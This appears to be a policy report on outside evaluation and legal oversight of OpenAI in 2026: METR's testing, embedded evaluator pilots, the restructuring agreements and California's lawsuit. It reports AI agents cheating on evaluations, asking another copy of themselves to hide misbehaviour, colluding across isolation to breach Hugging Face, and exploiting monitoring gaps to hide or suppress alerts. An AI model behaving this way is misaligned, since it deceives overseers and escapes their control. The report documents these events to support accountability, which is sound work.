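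METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made the model's ability very hard to measure. METR estimated that the model could complete tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither estimate, but it still judged that the model fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

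The incidents OpenAI disclosed included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the company had noticed these attempts and shared them. But if a later model is caught misbehaving less often, it may be safer or it may be better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR wrote that tests before release can't show which is true, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

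METR warned that its evaluation was not "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did have an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential material, and it said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone after the review.

OpenAI's usual contracts required evaluators to get written approval before publishing, according to sample clauses in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The clauses also make the contract's terms confidential, along with anything the evaluator produces with an unreleased model. An evaluator who thought the terms were too restrictive would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to describe them.

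### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

METR got much more access to OpenAI later that summer. After the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them two days at first, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

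METR published the results on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents' main aim was to learn how the evaluation would score them, not to steal the answers. The important finding about OpenAI's oversight is that its attempt to isolate the agents failed on a very large scale.

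Six days on site was too short for the three investigators to read all 70,000 items themselves. Each would have had to read about eight a minute for eight hours a day. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and acknowledged in their report that these have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also thought that researchers lacked good ways to understand what a large group of agents is trying to do, so more time would have solved only part of the problem. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, which may influence the article's criticism, but the investigators reported these limitations themselves.

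METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had the researchers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

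OpenAI received a 61-page report on the monitoring system. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the review ended. METR and Redwood had given OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it removed. They said they expected more openness in future.

The two groups found serious problems that had not shown up on any scorecard, but they depended on OpenAI for their time on site and for much of what they could publish.

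### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". In October METR said that such an evaluator would ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI soon set its own terms for outside assessors. Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) that the company published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for them to follow. The company wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, which an attacker could exploit as soon as the report came out, but it is harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, since publishing that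 would not help anyone attack the company.

A week later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the new programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions. Apollo suggested building each evaluation around specific safety claims by the developer, which the evaluator would try to confirm or disprove.

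OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | To assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records, monitoring data and approved staff | Two public reports, from which OpenAI can remove confidential information |
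| METR | To look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with a review of monitoring still under discussion | Versions of the model saved during that run, and its training, testing and monitoring records | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | To judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | A report on released models only |
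| Goodfire | To analyse what happens inside models during training and help fix problems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Lessons and findings as the work progresses, although OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Several of these tasks are valuable. For example, Apollo will look for models that try to undermine safeguards during internal use, and the public has almost no other way to learn about such attempts. OpenAI also agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits on its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as essential to the pilot.

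But the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR report, adds that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

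Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also points out that none of the four evaluators has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety rules. METR had asked to study internal incidents, which would have come closer to this. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz was still glad about the pilots, because no one had forced OpenAI to start them and the evaluators were mostly good choices.

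OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. AI developers also fear that evaluators' staff could take valuable secrets to rivals, which is a legitimate reason for caution when one organisation hopes to work inside several competing companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These rules, along with confidentiality agreements, could help protect the company's secrets, which makes it harder to justify keeping evaluators away from staff.

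Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators first, but OpenAI seems to have been the first company to use them, according to TecnoAndroid's November account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allows for outside review of a Risk Report. That review covers what the company has written about its risks, while an embedded evaluator could find problems that its staff had left out or never noticed. Anthropic's offer to act regardless of its rivals will be easier to judge when outsiders can read the terms it gives evaluators, as they can for several of OpenAI's agreements.

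### The October dismissals

OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators had already caused conflict within the company. The three safety researchers it dismissed in October had been closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face breach. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups.

OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information, and they call the accusation a pretext. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, he watched evaluators negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had publicly promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer.

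Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who helps an outside investigation constantly has to decide what to share, and may break a rule that the company made for good reasons. A company can also enforce such a rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the three shared and how OpenAI has treated similar cases.

The dismissals matter for later evaluations even if OpenAI was right to make them. An employee who sees three colleagues lose their jobs after working with evaluators has a strong reason to say as little as possible to future evaluators. California's frontier AI law offers limited help, because its whistleblower protections don't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR.

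Korbak later called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". All three dismissed researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support Korbak's claim that evaluators did not get the same access as employees.

### Four tests of trust

Trusting an evaluator here means having good reason to think it would find a serious problem and tell the people who need to know. Four questions help in judging this: who pays the evaluator, who chooses the questions it studies, who can publish the findings, and what happens after a bad one. Even an honest and highly skilled evaluator can fall short on several of these, because the developer sets most of the conditions.

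#### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. A fee can still influence an evaluator who hopes to be hired again. For example, an evaluator that receives $2 million a year from each of three developers would lose a third of those fees if it antagonised one of them.

The best evidence on independent evaluators comes from pollution auditing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings.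 The auditors became more truthful, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered. Evaluating an AI system also involves more judgement than measuring emissions from a chimney, which probably gives an evaluator more room to be lenient.

Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. METR relies on donations. It received $13.6 million in 2024, and donors committed about $71 million in six months of 2026, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR can now afford to turn down work on bad terms and hire more people to read records like those from Hugging Face. Donations remove only part of the pressure on evaluators, because a company can still take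 away their access. Donors don't control that access, though those who worry about AI may have their own preferences about what evaluators find.

Goodfire's independence is more doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still make OpenAI's models safer, but its reports are a weaker check on the company.

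#### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI decides the scope of all four assessments. METR can set its own priorities and decide what to examine next, but only within the training run OpenAI has selected. The largest run is a reasonable choice because it is a likely source of new dangers. But a company that knows one of its training runs went badly can always offer evaluators a different one.

A company can also narrow an assessment by choosing which staff are involved. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI also chooses which of its own employees Apollo may speak to freely. Von Arx argues that these conversations are how evaluators learn what they have missed.

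Apollo and OpenAI openly disputed the scope of the assignment in December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", as quoted in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had agreed to examine training, testing and internal use. Records of one stage of a model's training are not enough to judge whether it misbehaved in internal use.

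Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said that evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while talks continued. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) notes that neither side publicly identified a specific request OpenAI had refused.

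Without such an example, it's hard to know how much Apollo has lost. Nightingale's researchers expected that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. The dispute does show one benefit of the November terms, because under the sample contracts of 2025 Meinke might not have been free to describe his assignment at all.

#### Who can publish

Evaluators gained more freedom to publish during 2026. In June, OpenAI could legally block METR's conclusions if they rested on confidential information. In the summer review, METR and Redwood could not reveal what OpenAI had removed from their summary. The November agreements let Apollo and Transluce explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined.

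Some important restrictions remain. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about. Apollo can't publish something it learned in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding. But if an employee tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, and no document records it, OpenAI can keep the claim out of the report. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

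A simple calculation shows how much these conditions affect the value of a clean report. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious safety problem, and that the evaluator never raises a false alarm:

| Evaluator's position | Chance that the public learns of a real problem | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Broad access and freedom to publish | 80% | 5% |
| Broad access, but the company secretly removes half of the bad findings | 40% | 13% |
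| Freedom to publish, but narrow access | 20% | 17% |

In the table's invented example, a clean report from evaluators with broad access and freedom to publish lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to about 5%, while one from evaluators with narrow access hardly changes it. This difference explains why evaluators care so much about the right to describe the limits they worked under. Readers who don't know those limits may treat every clean report as though the evaluators had broad access and freedom to publish.

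#### What happens after a bad finding

Finding a problem helps only if the company fixes it. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI said it asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst misuse of an open model, gpt-oss. It changed its method in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. This is a good procedure because readers can judge the company's reasons.

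Other cases went less well. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 after correcting a weakness in its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that the final version blocked all the serious attacks it had verified. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the British AI Security Institute had been unable to test the final version properly. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring system either. The fixes may well have worked, but the public had to take the company's word for it, which outside evaluation is meant to avoid.

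Transluce has a better route for complaints because it can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that oversees the company's safety decisions. The committee will also receive the report with everything OpenAI removes from the public version, so people with authority over the company will see the worst findings.

Transluce's terms don't give it the power to delay a release or stop a training run. OpenAI's own staff are now expected to pause an activity when they can't rule out a serious alarm. Giving embedded evaluators a similar right would be a much larger concession, because a mistaken evaluator could cost the company millions of dollars. A more modest rule would require OpenAI to reply publicly to each serious finding and let the evaluator test the fix before releasing the model.

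### Audit levels and state laws

After leaving OpenAI, Miles Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for auditing frontier developers. AVERI has proposed four assurance levels that describe how confident an outsider can be in an auditor's conclusions.

At Level 1, the auditor examines particular AI systems for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly at this level. At higher levels, auditors look at more of the company, see more of its internal information and depend less on its honesty. Level 4 involves continuous checks that would catch even a company trying to deceive its auditors, and is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty. AVERI recommends Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and Level 2 as a near-term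 goal for the most advanced.

OpenAI's November pilots go beyond Level 1 in some respects, because evaluators work on site and see training records. But the pilots last only weeks or months, and OpenAI still chooses most of what the evaluators examine. This access may be enough to find honest mistakes, but it would not support the joint slowdown that Amodei wants, because each company would need auditors who could detect deliberate cheating by its rivals.

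Developers have so far admitted embedded evaluators voluntarily and can stop when the agreements end. Legislators can make admitting them mandatory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved when they release a new frontier model, but a developer can comply by disclosing that it used none. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois has since adopted an audit law.

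A legal duty to have an audit would have prevented some of the bargaining that Balesni described, since the company could not have refused to take part. The duty alone would not settle who pays the auditor, how much the auditor sees or whether anyone verifies the repairs. The plants in Gujarat were already legally required to have audits when their auditors were reporting false figures.

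## A civil-society coalition, the attorneys general and OpenAI

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI when it changed its corporate structure in October 2025, according to a count by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had opposed the change. It helped that the attorneys general could take the company to court, whereas an evaluator that OpenAI turns away can do little more than publish a complaint. People from two American advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, signed the coalition's latest report.

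### Why OpenAI needed two officials to agree

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. To raise money, it later set up a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 news emerged that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social purpose in its charter. Under this plan, the nonprofit would no longer have overseen the business.

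The people a charity is meant to help usually can't sue when its managers neglect its mission, so American states give that task to their attorneys general. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone, according to her office's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has similar duties because OpenAI operates there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites a law that makes him responsible for protecting charitable assets, including those of nonprofits from other states.

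OpenAI needed both attorneys general not to object to its plan, though it did not need a formal licence from either. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* explains that they could have complicated the plan or perhaps stopped it. Investors are also unlikely to put billions of dollars into a company while a court decides who controls it. The attorneys general could therefore withhold something OpenAI badly wanted, which graders and evaluators rarely can.

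### What the campaigners asked for

In an open letter of April 2025, Not For Private Gain's supporters asked the two attorneys general to stop the plan and keep the nonprofit in control. They were mainly worried that the nonprofit would lose that control, and they did not think a generous payment to it would make up for the loss. The coalition still considers overseeing the business the nonprofit's most important job, ahead of giving grants.

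Allied groups relied more on charity law. techyes' *A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG* describes a 29-page petition from nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations and letting private interests, particularly Microsoft, profit from what it had promised would be a public good. In *California AG Must Investigate OpenAI’s Non-Profit Status*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen also asked Bonta to act.

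These arguments suited the officials' powers. Neither official had general authority over how companies tested AI models, but both could ask whether a charity was keeping to its purpose. Because OpenAI's stated purpose was to make AGI benefit humanity, campaigners could present safety as a question the officials already had a duty to answer. This resembles Whittlestone's advice to choose policies that serve a goal officials already have.

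### The main safety terms

The two states negotiated largely the same terms. The most important ones for safety are:

- On safety and security issues, directors of the business must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the business develops and releases models. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
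- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the business, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors.
- The business must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
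- The business must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. Its senior staff must also be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter.

Not For Private Gain considers the first of these the most important. If delaying a model by two months would cost $2 billion in sales but make a serious cyberattack less likely, directors of most companies would weigh the lost sales against the risk. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to count the loss to shareholders, which removes much of the cost, C, from the decision rule.

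The duty may have a loophole, because a director could argue that the $2 billion serves the mission by paying for safety research and keeping OpenAI ahead of less careful rivals. Anthropic used a similar argument when it withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI also hasn't explained publicly which decisions it counts as safety and security issues, and a narrow definition would leave directors free to consider profit in all other decisions.

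Some of the concessions kept safeguards that already existed. The memorandum says the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and that its right to approve safety decisions is consistent with earlier practice. OpenAI was already based in San Francisco when it promised to keep its headquarters in California.

These terms still matter because OpenAI can no longer drop them quietly. It must tell the California attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. The Superalignment team had no such protection when OpenAI failed to give it the computing power it had promised.

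### How much the coalition can claim

Jennings began her review on 9 October 2024, about six months before the open letter. She says she aimed from the start to put the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it a fair deal. She also hired independent lawyers and financial advisers. Her aims cover most of the terms above, so she would probably have sought something similar without the coalition. But she described them after the negotiations had ended, when she had a reason to present the result as what she had always wanted.

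The officials' concern about children's safety also seems to have come from elsewhere. In early September 2025, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about the suicide of a 16-year-old in California and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Relatives or reports had linked both cases to ChatGPT. The letter told OpenAI that it and the rest of the industry were "not where they need to be" on safety. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, said the company was fully committed to addressing the officials' concerns. OpenAI had announced parental controls and other changes that week.

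Bonta told The San Francisco Standard that he cared about the outcome and would let OpenAI decide how to achieve it. Less than three weeks later he said he was "encouraged" after speaking to Altman, according to Bloomberg's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). The following month OpenAI agreed to continue reducing risks to teenagers, a concession better explained by the deaths than by the campaign.

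The campaigners can most plausibly claim to have helped keep the nonprofit in control. When OpenAI dropped its original plan in May 2025, shortly after the open letter, it said it had listened to civic leaders as well as the attorneys general. Jennings says she and Bonta prompted the change. Public support probably made it easier for the two officials to insist on better terms, but nobody outside the negotiations can say which terms they would have given up without it.

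The coalition did not get everything it wanted. It calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" and considers the remaining safeguards notably weaker than the original ones. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI didn't respond when asked how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

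### Has OpenAI kept to the terms?

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 concessions:

| Rating | Number of terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit can appoint directors, and its committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
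| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety, and the nonprofit gets enough resources |
| Uncertain | 1 | OpenAI has conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| Too early to judge | 2 | OpenAI appoints a second nonprofit-only director and publishes an annual report |

The largest group consists of terms the coalition presumes OpenAI has kept, mostly because it has seen no sign of a breach. Much of the relevant evidence is not public, including the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right. The attorneys general can see more of it, since the memorandum entitles California to a copy of that contract.

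The strongest evidence of OpenAI's compliance is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that the company had not resisted. This partly answers Weissman, because the committee had used its power to slow the business down. But Kolter did not say why the models were delayed or for how long, so it's hard to tell whether the delays hurt the business much.

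The coalition's doubts about the mission-only duty rest mainly on the Hugging Face breach, which it thinks OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided. The breach is good evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence that directors put profit first. The duty applies to directors, but the people known to have let the evaluation continue in June were on-call staff, and nobody has shown publicly that the board knew about the earlier warnings. OpenAI says the safety committee is overseeing its investigation of the incident.

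The complaint about resources is more convincing. The committee's members all work part-time, and the coalition found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, but it still had no chief executive in September. At the same trial, Taylor described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the business was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. The business may do that work day to day, but a committee that depends entirely on it for information would struggle to notice what it has missed.

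Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the board of the business. By the coalition's count, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who joined in July 2026 run companies that are large OpenAI customers. The agreements let the board of the business decide whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

The coalition also considers OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 a weaker version of the company's older *Preparedness Framework*. For instance, OpenAI commits in the older document to working with outside evaluators, but says in the newer one only that it "may" seek their input. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each failure to follow the newer document, which gives the company a reason to promise less in it.

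Neither attorney general appears to have announced a finding that OpenAI broke the restructuring agreements. Bonta did sue the company, but under other laws.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. Reuters reports that this was the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. None of Bonta's allegations has been tested in court. He brought two claims:

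- **Unfair competition.** California bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested its models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
- **Public nuisance.** This covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

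Nuisance claims against AI companies are unusual, although Florida brought one earlier in 2026 when it sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. Such claims suit harms spread over many victims, because a website owner who spends a few thousand dollars cleaning up after an AI agent is unlikely to sue OpenAI alone.

California Attorney General Bonta blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's culture, which he says put growth and fast model development ahead of safety and accountability. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he also points out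 that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings would help him argue that the attack was foreseeable.

The allegation about culture will be harder to prove than the events, many of which OpenAI has described publicly. A missed warning can result from one person's bad decision. To show that the company's habits caused it, Bonta would need evidence that staff repeatedly chose speed over safety, or that managers rewarded them for doing so.

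Bonta also called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to test its models safely. He also wants it to order the return of money gained through unfair practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court found one violation by each defendant in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company that investors valued at $852 billion in March 2026. If it instead counted a separate violation for each of a million people whom OpenAI had misled, they would total $5 billion.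 An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the penalties.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he adds that the company had published technical and independent reports on the breach, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes the last claim. Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack* quotes his allegation that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted messages.

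No court had ruled on either claim by late November. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, reported nothing new except that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter.

Civil-society groups had gone to the same court four days before Bonta, but they sued five companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok. Public Citizen is also a plaintiff, and one of the lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also signed Not For Private Gain's September assessment. The restructuring memorandum applies only to OpenAI and the attorney general, so campaigners who want to act without Bonta have to rely on other laws.

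### Does liability make companies safer?

Supporters of liability argue that companies will take more care if they bear a larger share of the harm they cause (s in the decision rule). The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues similarly that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Liability also doesn't require officials to know in advance which safeguards work best, because a company that expects to pay for a breach can choose the cheapest way to prevent one, much as Bonta let OpenAI decide how to protect children.

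Lawsuits can also reveal information. The public learned about the safety committee's two formal requests for delay because Kolter had to answer questions under oath. If California's case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, Bonta's lawyers may see internal messages that OpenAI would never give to a grader or an embedded evaluator. A settlement could keep much of that material private.

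Opponents worry that liability encourages companies to disclose less. Bonta's case relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including its October report that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A rival that investigated less thoroughly, or did not publish its findings, would have given him less evidence. Lawyers at other companies may therefore advise against searching for old incidents, publishing technical reports or inviting evaluators in.

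Whether a company gains by hiding an incident depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose an incident will cost a company $10 million in penalties once it becomes public. If the company reports the incident, it pays the full $10 million, but if it hides the incident and the chance of discovery is 20%, it expects to pay $2 million. An extra penalty for hiding incidents would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper, because 20% of $50 million is $10 million. If the chance of discovery rose to 50%, an extra penalty of just over $10 million would be enough.

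Independent researchers and well-protected whistleblowers make liability more effective because they raise the chance of discovery. According to Reuters, AI companies disclosed some agent breakouts only after independent researchers had found them. Courts and legislators could also reduce penalties for companies that report incidents promptly. California's claims give companies some reason to be open about incidents, since they accuse OpenAI of misleading the public as well as causing harm. But a company can also avoid misleading the public by saying less about safety.

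Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is partly fair, since Anthropic's and Meta's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's breach was more serious because hundreds of agents coordinated their actions and the company had noticed warning signs months earlier. Bonta was also examining Anthropic in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. A prosecutor with limited staff may reasonably begin with the worst known case. But if California never acts against comparable failures by OpenAI's competitors, those companies will have less reason to spend money on preventing them and more reason to conceal them.

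## Nuclear power and chemicals, two industries that policed themselves

A bad accident can damage a whole industry, not just the one company that a lawsuit like California's targets. After disasters in 1979 and 1984, American nuclear operators and chemical manufacturers each set up a programme to raise safety standards across their own industry. Both programmes have run for decades, so they offer a longer record than AI can for judging whether companies can police one another.

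### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for stricter government rules and told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, checks that plants obey the law, while INPO pushes them to do better than the law requires.

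*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) gives the best-known explanation of why rival companies agreed to this. Rees interviewed well over 100 people and described the industry's safety practices before the accident as appalling. He argued that the operators changed because an accident at any one plant would hurt all of them. A nuclear executive quoted in NEI Insight (1999) said the operators had realised that "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

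Suppose there are 26 operators with one plant each, and an accident anywhere would cost every operator $1 billion. A $5 million precaution lowers the chance of an accident at one plant by 0.1 percentage points. An operator that takes it alone avoids an expected loss of only $1 million, so it has no financial reason to do so. If all 26 take it, each pays $5 million and avoids an expected loss of $26 million. But an operator that secretly skips the precaution would still be $4 million better off, so an agreement to take it needs inspectors and a penalty of more than $4 million.

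In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for the oil industry. It reported that INPO inspected each of the 66 US nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spend two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site, and a week or two writing and reviewing their report. They watch staff do simulator exercises and look at how the plant corrects its mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to treat safety as box-ticking.

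INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals every grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the others on the spot. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10% to 15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Unlike public ratings of AI companies, these grades come from people who have seen the plant, and the grades go directly to executives who can pay for repairs.

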